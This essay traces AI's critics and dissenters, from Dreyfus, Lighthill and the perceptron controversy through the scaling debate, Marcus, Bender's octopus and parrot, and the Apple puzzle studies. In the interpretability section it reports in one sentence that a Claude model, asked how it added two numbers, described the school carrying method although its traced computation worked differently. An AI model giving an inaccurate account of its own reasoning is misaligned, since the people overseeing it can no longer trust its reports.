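Hubert Dreyfus was AI's first prominent critic, though he did not build an alternative to the approach he criticized. He was a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had one of the leading laboratories for symbolic AI. In the summer of 1964, the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, hired him to study the philosophical questions that thinking machines raised.

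### Dreyfus and the limits of rules

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) began by comparing the field's predictions with its results. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Three years later a chess program Simon had helped to write lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Machine translation had cost five government agencies about 16 million dollars, and researchers still could not make a program choose the right word from context. Dreyfus found that problem solving had also stagnated after early success, and that pattern recognition had had rather less early success. He objected to counting every small success as a step towards intelligence, writing that by that standard the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon.

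Dreyfus's explanation was that people notice what matters before they calculate, which the programs did not do. A chess program counts out moves and replies, and because their number grows exponentially, it needs rules of thumb, or heuristics, to decide which ones to ignore. A good player first notices, for example, that a rook is undefended, and only then counts out moves. Dreyfus argued that cues from all over the board, of which the player is only dimly aware, make one area look promising.

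Dreyfus also thought that people could leave a concept vague until they needed it to be precise. To program a computer to avoid danger in chess, someone has to define danger. But whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and whether a capture would expose the king, and some of these depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A definition that leaves these factors out leads to crude play, and he thought one that included them all would make the program reason in a circle.

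He concluded that digital computers could handle rote association and simple formal systems, such as checkers, but would make limited progress at chess and none at everyday activities such as understanding language or recognizing varied patterns. Significant advances there, he argued, would need "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only existing prototype was the brain.

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus extended this into an attack on symbolic AI's assumptions that people think by following rules and that someone could write down all human knowledge explicitly. Drawing on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he argued that much of what people know is tacit skill, which they can use but cannot spell out. Recognizing a face or driving to work depends on having a body, goals and a shared background that nobody could list as facts.

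Dreyfus recalled that MIT's AI researchers dared not be seen having lunch with him, and Simon called the RAND report garbage. The mathematician Seymour Papert, a leader of AI research at MIT, wrote a long memo against him, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). Papert remarked that taxi drivers and his maiden Aunt Agatha believed the same things and expressed them just as well. His serious objection was that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. He argued, much as people who believe in scaling do today, that even if the programs of the 1950s had failed because the tasks were too hard for the machines, a machine with a million times the capacity might succeed.

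In 1967 Dreyfus played the MIT program Mac Hack and lost in 37 moves, according to the Chessgames page *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*. Papert wrote that he had arranged the game, but in an account on the Chess Programming Wiki, the program's author, Richard Greenblatt, recalled that a colleague, Gerald Sussman, brought Dreyfus over. AI researchers were delighted by the result, but Mac Hack was not a strong player. *Chess for All Ages* (2017) found that its provisional American ratings that year were 1338 and later 1493, far below the 2000 that marks an expert. The game did show that a computer could now play amateur chess, though Dreyfus had been right when he wrote that none could in 1965.

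People later claimed that Dreyfus had said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess, or ever play good chess. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, found neither statement in his report. They were less sure about Dreyfus's own later claim that he had said from the beginning that computers could in principle play world-champion chess. This followed from other things he wrote, but he had also listed chess as an "uncomputable" game.

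Martin and Williams reconstruct Dreyfus's reasoning as a process of elimination. A program could count out every continuation, but that would take far too long. It could use a mathematical shortcut, as in the matchstick game nim, but nobody had one for chess. Or it could use experts' heuristics to ignore pointless moves, but Dreyfus thought experts could not put what they knew into rules. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, combined its search with a fourth method, a database of 700,000 grandmaster games. When a position had occurred before, the machine favored moves that strong players had often chosen and won with, so it benefited from experts' judgment without anyone having to turn that judgment into rules.

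Dreyfus made a similar mistake about AI as a whole. He was right that nobody would write down the rules for recognizing a face, but neural networks running on digital computers learn such skills from examples. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, noted that these networks outperformed people in all four areas where Dreyfus saw stagnation except problem solving. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics too.

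Researchers eventually accepted much of what Dreyfus had said about rules. According to Physics World, later ideas about intelligence in AI developed partly by incorporating parts of his critique. One convert was Terry Winograd, whose program SHRDLU had been a showpiece of symbolic AI. Researchers might have come around sooner if Dreyfus had been more polite. Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed many of the people involved for her history of the field, thought his derision had alienated people he might have enlightened.

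### A moral objection and an official one

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, disagreed with Dreyfus but made a point of eating lunch with him. In 1966 he had published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by finding keywords in what a person typed and fitting the person's words into ready-made replies. It understood nothing of what people typed, and Weizenbaum was disturbed by how readily they confided in it. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Some psychiatrists thought that programs like it could treat patients.

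In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum wrote that he saw no way to put a limit on how intelligent a machine might become. He argued instead that computers ought not to do certain things even if they could. He distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by calculating, from choosing, which takes judgment that comes from having lived a human life. He therefore thought no machine should act as a judge or a therapist. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called the book "moralistic and incoherent".

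Technical progress cannot settle this dispute, because Weizenbaum did not predict failure. He opposed speech recognition, which now works on ordinary phones, partly because he thought it would make conversations easier to monitor. That concern becomes more serious as the technology improves.

James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, had much more influence on funding than Dreyfus because he was writing for the people who awarded the grants. Britain's Science Research Council asked him to assess AI and published his report in 1973. He found the results disappointing and put much of the blame on what he called the combinatorial explosion. The number of possibilities grows so quickly with the size of a problem that a program can do well on a toy example and fail on a real one. Dreyfus had written much the same about chess.

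Lighthill divided the field into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and robotics, which was supposed to connect the other two. According to the sociologist Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), he wanted automation to work closely with engineering and the brain models with psychology and neurobiology, and he wanted the two to absorb robotics. This left little reason for AI to exist as a separate field. McCarthy and Donald Michie, who led AI research in Edinburgh, argued against him in a televised debate, but the council cut funding for AI, mainly for robotics.

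American funders also cut robotics in the 1970s, but mostly for reasons unrelated to Lighthill. Growth in American science funding had slowed from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's budget for 1970 required military research to have a direct military use. Lighthill had been largely right about what was possible on the machines of the time. British funding returned in the early 1980s, through a program called Alvey, because the government was responding to a large Japanese computing project, not because it had found him wrong about the science.

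Lighthill's report gave brain-like networks as much attention as symbolic AI. That choice looks better now than it did at the time, when most American AI researchers had dismissed such networks.

### The perceptron and what Minsky and Papert proved

The American rejection of neural networks followed a long fight over the perceptron, a simple network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed at Cornell in the late 1950s. It had a "retina" of points that could be on or off. Each association unit took input from some of these points. An output unit multiplied each association unit's signal by an adjustable weight, added the results, and fired if the total passed a threshold. Training changed only this one layer of weights, which is why people call the network a single-layer perceptron. Rosenblatt claimed, correctly, that if any set of weights could do a task, his training procedure would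 find one in a finite number of corrections.

After a press conference in 1958, *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy, which paid for the perceptron work, expected a machine that would walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious. In the demonstration, a simulated perceptron only had to identify whether a square was on the left or the right, and it was correct 97 times out of 100. Olazaran points out that it could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size, because it judged similarity by how much two images overlapped on its retina.

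Marvin Minsky, who had been at high school with Rosenblatt and now led symbolic AI at MIT, set out with Papert to establish what perceptrons could not do. The simplest example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the output unit sees inputs x₁ and x₂ separately and fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold θ. It needs weights that meet four conditions:

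- With both inputs off it must stay silent, so 0 ≤ θ.
- With only the first on it must fire, so w₁ > θ.
- With only the second on it must fire, so w₂ > θ.
- With both on it must stay silent, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any that do.

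Adding a middle layer solves the problem. One middle unit fires when at least one input is on, another fires when both are, and the output unit subtracts the second signal from the first. Researchers in the 1960s knew that such networks were more powerful but not how to train them, because a wrong output does not show which middle unit caused the error.

Exclusive-or is the smallest case of parity, the problem of deciding whether an odd number of points is on. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit is connected to every point on the retina, which defeats the purpose of combining small pieces of local evidence. They found a similar problem with connectedness, deciding whether a figure is all in one piece.

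One of their proofs about connectedness works much like the argument above. It uses a long figure in two pieces and association units that each receive input from only a small area, so that none covers both ends. A certain change at the left end joins the pieces, so it has to push the total above the threshold. A certain change at the right end also joins them and has to do the same. Making both changes pushes the total higher still, so the perceptron classifies the figure as connected, even though it is now in two pieces again.

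Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. This was a fair defense of the perceptron as a model of human perception, but a weaker one of it as a general-purpose machine, since an ordinary computer program solves both problems easily. Block's better point was that Rosenblatt's group regarded the single-layer network as "a temporary handhold", a first step towards networks with more layers.

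Minsky and Papert proved very little about multilayer networks. They offered only an "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron to many layers was "sterile", and they called testing that judgement an important research problem.

### How a theorem came to close a field

Most researchers nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that this reading became official because symbolic AI had become the established approach and its supporters controlled money and authority. People working on neural networks had read the results differently at the time. Bernard Widrow, who built networks at Stanford, told Olazaran that he had thought the book was good mathematics but "pretty much irrelevant", because his group was already working on more complicated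 systems.

By 1969, though, hardly anyone was in a position to reply. Widrow had moved on to signal processing for antennas and telephones. A group at the Stanford Research Institute had turned to symbolic robotics after its money for neural networks ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons, but his main supporter, the Office of Naval Research, gave grants of only around 40,000 or 50,000 dollars. He never won over ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Marvin Denicoff of the naval office told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, on his 43rd birthday. So the book did less to stop the research than its reputation suggests, but it gave people a reason not to resume it.

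Olazaran denies that there was anything "logical" or "rational" in the step from the theorems to the rejection of neural networks. He is right that the theorems did not justify it, but his interviews contain good technical reasons for doubt. No one had an effective way to train several layers, and Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt through the Office of Naval Research, thought a larger machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the day. Researchers who expected little from neural networks in the 1970s were making a reasonable forecast, and it was correct for that decade, but they were wrong if they treated the question as permanently settled.

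Minsky and Papert's accounts of their book *Perceptrons* also changed. In 1981 Minsky told an interviewer that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book "put a stop to those". After neural networks had come back into fashion, Papert (1988) compared the standard history to a fairy tale in which he had a role, and complained that AI researchers had wrongly taken his and Minsky's work as proof that neural networks were universally bad.

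### The connectionists from 1970 to 2012

A few people carried on, including Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan, Stephen Grossberg in the United States and Geoffrey Hinton in Britain. Most of this work moved towards psychology and neuroscience, and a larger share of it was now in Europe. Olazaran describes these researchers as individuals without the strength to form a rival camp.

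In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, a way to train networks with several layers. Several people had worked out versions of it earlier, including Paul Werbos in 1974. Each unit gives a smoothly varying output instead of either firing or not, so a small change in any weight changes the final error by a small amount. The procedure measures the error at the output, works backwards layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight contributed, and then adjusts all the weights. Backpropagation trained the middle units that exclusive-or requires, which answered the question Minsky and Papert had left open.

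Interest in connectionism grew quickly. Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, wrote in 1988 that only about five years earlier the approach had been "an obscure cult claiming a few true believers" (quoted in Chauvet, 2018, *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*). In an essay the same year, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, contrasted a symbolic school that took problem solving as its model of intelligence with a neural-network school that took learning. They welcomed the second school's return but doubted that a network would generalize as people do unless it had something like human needs and a human body.

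Neural networks then went out of fashion a second time. Other statistical methods of the 1990s had tidier mathematics and did as well or better on small datasets, which were all that most researchers had. Yann LeCun's networks at Bell Labs read handwritten digits well enough for banks to use them on checks, but most computer vision researchers still designed their features by hand. From 2004, a modest grant from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research helped Hinton, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and a few others continue their work on neural networks.

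In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, where programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. The network had 60 million parameters, and they trained it on 1.2 million images using two graphics cards. The right answer was missing from its five best guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years nearly all of computer vision had switched to neural networks.

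The connectionists had been right, but few of them could have explained in 1990 what was limiting their networks. Hooker noted that most of the ingredients of deep learning dated from the 1980s. Some training techniques were newer, but the biggest change was in the amount of data and computation. In 1968 Papert had told Dreyfus to ask what a much bigger computer could do, and that question turned out to matter just as much for the networks that Papert and Minsky had called sterile.

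### The early believers in scaling

The ImageNet result persuaded most of the field to use neural networks, but not to believe that making them bigger was the main route to intelligence. Researchers mostly earned recognition for new architectures and algorithms. Sutskever was unusually blunt in arguing for scale, saying at a major machine learning conference in 2014 that success was guaranteed with a large dataset and a very big network. A year later he helped found OpenAI, where Amodei wrote his 2017 internal document on the same theme.

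There was already some evidence for scaling. Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu reported in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) that error fell as a power law of the amount of data in translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech. This was over two years before OpenAI's better-known paper on the subject. At OpenAI, also in 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, and found that one of its units had come to track whether a review was favorable.

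Some believers in scaling had doubted it at first. In 2018 OpenAI's researchers were training a system to play the video game Dota 2, in which a match lasts about 45 minutes and the benefit of a decision may appear only much later. They wrote that their field, themselves included, had generally expected such long tasks to need fundamentally new methods. Instead they ran an existing reinforcement learning algorithm with far more computation. In April 2019, a month after Sutton published The Bitter Lesson, their system beat the world champions.

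In his 2020 essay, Gwern described OpenAI as betting, like a start-up, on a truth that better-funded rivals did not accept. The 2022 survey of language researchers suggests he was right that the view was unusual. But these dissenters never lacked funding the way Rosenblatt did. Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, a year before GPT-3, so the dissenters could afford the experiment that would test their view.

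GPT-3 largely vindicated them on predictability and ability, but not on sufficiency. This history also comes mostly from the side that prevailed. Amodei's document was internal, and people tend to remember having been more certain than they were.

### The dissenters people forget

Dreyfus and Lighthill were right about the limits of existing methods, and the connectionists and early believers in scaling were right about the promise of a new one. Minsky and Papert, whose criticism of the then-fashionable perceptron prevailed, were right about its single-layer form but wrong about its successors. Dreyfus wrongly concluded from the failure of hand-written rules that digital computers would not be enough. All three had good evidence against an existing method but mistakenly extended it to methods that nobody had yet made work.

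None of this shows that a minority is likely to be right. These people are famous because later events made them interesting. Suppose that 100 small groups dissent from their field and 5 turn out to be right. If historians remember 4 of those 5, and only 4 of the 95 that were wrong, half of the dissenters they remember will have been right, compared with 5% of all dissenters. AI has had plenty of dissenters who did not succeed. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, as logical statements, and worked on it until he died in 2023. He was as stubborn as Hinton and faced as much doubt, but Cyc never came close to general intelligence.

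Famous cases can also suggest patterns that aren't there. Chauvet saw a 30-year cycle in AI, in which dramatic successes lead to philosophical criticism and then to unexpected difficulties or stagnation. He dated the start of the rounds of criticism to around 1958, 1988 and 2018. Anyone who relied on that cycle in 2018 would have expected neural networks to run into trouble, but GPT-3 was released in 2020.

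## The view that learning patterns from text does not give reliable understanding

Gary Marcus has made much the same argument against neural networks since the 1990s, that they do well on cases that resemble their training examples but cannot be trusted on others. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues that text alone cannot teach a system what words mean. People often cite the two together, but either could be right without the other, because a system might be reliable without understanding anything, and people make mistakes even about things they understand.

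### Even numbers and odd numbers

Much of Marcus's case goes back to a small experiment from 1997, which Marcus (2018) describes again in *Deep Learning* as a warning to the modern field. He trained simple networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, with one unit for each digit, and used only even numbers as training examples. The networks learned to copy those numbers and some even numbers they had never seen, but they failed on all the odd ones. Given 15, for example, a network would answer 14. Adding more units or layers did not help.

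A network of this kind trained to copy even numbers fails on odd ones. Even numbers in binary end in 0, so the last output unit learns to stay off. Training adjusts a connection in proportion to the signal that passes through it, and the last input unit is off in every example, so training cannot link it to the last output unit. Given 15, which is 1111 in binary, the network returns 1110, which is 14. A person who sees the same examples learns the rule "repeat whatever comes in", which contains a variable that can stand for any number.

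In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus developed this into a theory that minds need three things the networks of the time lacked: rules that work on variables, structures that nest inside one another as clauses do in a sentence, and a way to tell an individual apart from its kind. He and his colleagues had found that seven-month-old infants could pick up a pattern such as "ga ti ga" from two minutes of nonsense syllables and recognize it in new ones. The infants evidently did not need thousands of examples, though the finding does not show how they learned the pattern.

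Marcus calls the first kind of generalization interpolation, or filling in between known cases, and the second extrapolation, or going beyond them. His 2018 paper lists ten problems with deep learning and traces many of them to poor extrapolation. A program that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle. When other researchers added an irrelevant sentence to reading-test passages, the average accuracy of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. Both are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

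Marcus also granted that with infinite data and computing power there might be "little need for any other technique". Both he and believers in scaling can accept the experiment's result, since training on odd numbers as well would have fixed the failure. They disagree about whether a large enough body of text would cover nearly all the important cases, because Marcus expects the world to keep producing new ones.

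Some items on Marcus's 2018 list have held up better than others. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no way to learn a concept from a verbal definition, and gave the example of a "schmister", a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Two years later, OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words, and it used the words correctly in sentences, though nobody had designed it to. Sensitivity to irrelevant sentences lasted longer. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added an irrelevant remark to school mathematics problems, and the accuracy of some models fell by as much as 65%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell by less than a fifth.

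Marcus told Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function". The distinction is clear for copying numbers, which has an exact rule, but less clear for most of language and common sense, where no one has managed to write the rule down, as Dreyfus pointed out long ago.

Marcus's remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit rules, programs or logic. A rule of algebra works on any number, even one very different from those in earlier examples. Marcus compares the combination to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's two systems of thought, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. He wants to keep neural networks, and he accepts that symbols alone did badly at recognizing images and speech.

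### What the 2022 essay did and did not predict

Marcus made the case to a general audience in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an article in Nautilus. As some recent evidence for the hybrid approach, he cited a contest at the end of 2021 to play NetHack, a dungeon game whose map is new every time. A purely symbolic program had beaten the best deep learning entry by three to one.

He wrote that the so-called scaling laws were "mere observations that might not hold forever". In a sentence that both sides paraphrase, he wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning" and that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He cited results from DeepMind and Google in which larger models became more fluent but improved little, or not at all, in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also objected that predicting words is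 a poor measure of comprehension.

Marcus was tentative about an approaching slowdown. His essay gives no date, model size or task at which scaling would stop helping, and he did not write that progress had ended or that the next model would be no better. He was much firmer that deep learning would not be enough. He expected it to prove "only a tiny part of what we need to build" for trustworthy AI, and added, "No single AI approach will ever be enough on its own."

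Opponents who ridiculed the essay usually read it as a forecast of imminent stagnation, an understandable reading given its title. Marcus has also made it sound bolder than it was. In *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, he wrote of the idea that scaling alone would lead to AGI, "I said it would never work." That fits his view that scaling alone is not enough, but it leaves out the essay's "may" and "perhaps". He was closer to the original in the earlier *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, where he wrote that he had been agnostic about how many leaps were still to come. He also admitted that the essay had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing researched reports, might work.

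A prediction of "diminishing returns" is hard to test. The scaling laws themselves describe diminishing returns, so predicting them adds something new only if it means that useful abilities would soon stop improving much. Marcus told Hoffmann that he coined the phrase in the 2022 essay, but his 2018 paper opens with a quotation from François Chollet, then at Google, who thought deep learning had entered "diminishing returns territory" for most of its successful applications by 2017. Marcus had already written in 2018 that deep learning might be approaching a wall, and that he had anticipated this in 2012.

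### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They define meaning as the relation between a form and what the speaker wants to convey with it, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that someone who has only the forms cannot work out what speakers want to convey with them.

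In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and answers in his place. It handles small talk about sunsets well. But when the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks how to improve it, the octopus can only send vague praise, because it doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is. When she writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it can't give her any useful advice.

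Their second example is a hypothetical system that has read all the Java code on the internet but has never seen a program run or seen its output. They argue that asking this system to run a program would be unfair, since nothing in its training showed what the code does.

Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, which produced nonsense. Any current chatbot gives sensible advice, so the story was a poor guide to what language models would be able to do. The octopus learned from only two people's messages, whereas a language model is trained on trillions of words, including many about bears. Defenders of the argument can answer that useful advice does not prove understanding. That position is coherent, but it no longer predicts what a model will fail at, so it has no bearing on whether scaling will produce human-level ability.

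Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill disputed the definition in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argue that much of a word's meaning lies in how it relates to other words, since people talk competently about things they have never encountered or that do not exist. A model could learn such relations from text. The argument is stronger for "prime number" than for "red" or "itchy".

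The argument also applies only to systems that learn from form alone. Bender and Koller accepted that pairing text with something else, such as pictures or tests of what a program does, could supply some meaning. Companies have since trained models on images, on human ratings of their answers, and on programming tasks in which the model runs its code and sees the result. The example of a system that has never seen a Java program run fits GPT-2 but not a coding agent.

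### The parrot

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which Bender wrote with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, is best known for its title and for the dispute at Google that ended with Gebru and Mitchell leaving the company. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The term "stochastic parrot" describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning.

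Most of the paper, though, is about the drawbacks of ever larger models, which could be serious even if scaling did lead to AGI. On energy use, Bender and colleagues cited an estimate that a single training experiment had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, calculated later in 2021 that this estimate was 88 times too high. They also estimated that training GPT-3 had emitted 552 tonnes, so the worry about larger models was reasonable even though the cited figure was wrong.

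Bender and colleagues also argued that a huge collection of text is not necessarily diverse. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and about two thirds of Reddit users in the United States were men and a similar share were under 30. Companies were also collecting more text than anyone could document, which makes it hard to find out where a model's prejudices come from.

The remark about parrots supports the paper's point that people automatically look for a mind behind fluent text, and so trust text that nobody is accountable for. The paper's example is from 2017, when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook's software had translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Bender and colleagues recommended that developers weigh such harms before building a model, and put more effort into choosing and documenting data than into collecting as much as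 possible.

### What researchers found inside

Researchers can partly test whether a model only stitches forms together by examining its internal activity. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model was given only sequences of square names, without the board or the rules, yet it almost never produced an illegal move. The researchers then trained a second, much smaller network to predict what was on each square from the model's internal activity. It was wrong on about 2% of squares, compared with 26% when it used the activity of an untrained model.

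The researchers tested whether the model used its internal board by altering the model's activity to change the color of a piece on that board. The model's next moves changed to suit the new position. This is good evidence that predicting sequences can produce a working model of whatever generated them, at least in a small closed world with exact rules and millions of example games.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. It gave valid routes almost every time, but the map they reconstructed from its answers included streets that do not exist, some running over others. Closing 1% of the real streets cut its accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. The model had learned enough structure for ordinary trips but not for detours, as Marcus would expect.

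*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum while another computes the last digit exactly, and the model combines them to get 95. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the one. The traced method doesn't fit neatly into Marcus's distinction, since one pathway approximates and the other is close to a rule.

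### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple ran the best-known test of whether reasoning models had overcome such weaknesses. They used puzzles because a puzzle can be made harder without changing its rules and a simulator can check every move.

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. All the other disks must move to the spare peg before the largest can move, and then move again onto it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves needed and adds one, for a total of 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers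 and rearranging stacks of blocks.

The team gave each model 25 attempts at every puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On easy puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models while producing less text. Reasoning models were ahead on medium puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on hard ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, was nearly perfect at Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. In River Crossing they mostly failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

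Two details seemed especially damaging. As the puzzles got harder, the models at first wrote more, but near the point of collapse they wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting a correct algorithm in the prompt barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues gave essentially the same explanation as Marcus, suggesting that large River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web, so that models had seen few of them in training.

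Marcus welcomed the study in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, and pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the same puzzle with AI in 1957. He conceded that many people also go wrong with eight disks, but answered that this is why people invented computers. He was then holding the models to the standard of a computer rather than a person, since a system could lose track after a hundred moves, write a program instead, and still be as capable as a person.

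### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The most widely shared reply to the study, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days and credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. The Decoder reported that Lawsen had meant it as a joke and that it contained many mistakes, but two of its objections to the study's first version were correct. Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, and at about ten tokens a move, the answer would be five times the length limit. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the study gave models a score of zero for not solving it.

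Shojaee and colleagues removed both sets of cases in a revision, and the collapse remained. Eight disks take 255 moves, or roughly 2,500 tokens, which is far below the limit. Lawsen granted this and suggested that models stop before the limit to keep their answers short, since one had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some failures, but it does not explain why models typically made an illegal move about 40 moves into the eight-disk puzzle, because stopping early leaves a list unfinished without making the moves in it illegal.

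Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. Nearly all the answers were right, though he ran only a few trials. Textbooks have printed that program for decades, so the correct answers show little about reasoning, but they do show that a model can produce the general rule and still fail to apply it move by move.

### Small errors over many moves

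If each move is right with probability p, the chance of getting all M moves right is p to the power M. Because every disk doubles M, even a steady rate of small slips looks like a sudden collapse:

| Disks | Moves | Each move 99% reliable | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% | 66% |
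| 15 | 32,767 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 4% |

This cannot be the whole explanation. A model that is nearly perfect over 31 moves should usually get well past move 40 in a longer puzzle, so its slips must become more frequent as the puzzle grows. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant, independent error rate fits the data badly. They propose that small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the relevant earlier tokens, add up over a long task until one of them tips the model into a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of plausible wrong directions. When q is 2, it reduces to

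accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 99.8% at length 40, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. The curve is flat and then falls steeply, with no point at which the model switches to a worse way of reasoning. The formula fitted most of their eight tasks well, across three models and 200,000 prompts, but it failed completely in one case.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested execution separately from planning by giving models the plan. Each model received a table matching words to numbers, then a list of words, and had to keep a running total of the corresponding numbers. The smaller open models became less accurate as they went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made them more likely to make new ones. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on reasoning models. GPT-5 could carry out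 more than 2,100 steps in one go, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

Their arithmetic favors scaling. If the error rate is constant, the longest task a model can complete half the time is ln 0.5 / ln p steps, where p is its accuracy on each step. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% lengthens that task from 69 steps to about 690, even though the gain looks tiny on a benchmark.

Outside help can reduce the errors much further. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes over a million moves, using fairly small models without long reasoning (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). An ordinary program gave the models one move at a time, collected repeated answers, and accepted an answer once it led every other by a set number of votes. If a model is right 99% of the time, its votes are independent and there is only one rival answer, a four-vote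 lead cuts the error rate to about one in 100 million per move. The models had the general ability to make a legal next move, but people had to decide what counted as a step and build the checks. The system is a small example of the kind of hybrid Marcus recommends, and of a harness.

### Newer models on the same kind of puzzle

Accumulated errors explain failures on River Crossing less well, because an 11-move puzzle is too short for small slips to build up, and the model has to search for a solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) varied the size of the boat and found that models could solve versions with more than 100 pairs, provided a solution existed. The models still had trouble with Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work through it in stages. The River Crossing result weakens the claim that models cannot handle such constraints at all. But with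 a boat that holds four, any number of pairs can cross by repeating one routine, so the large puzzles may be easier than the small ones.

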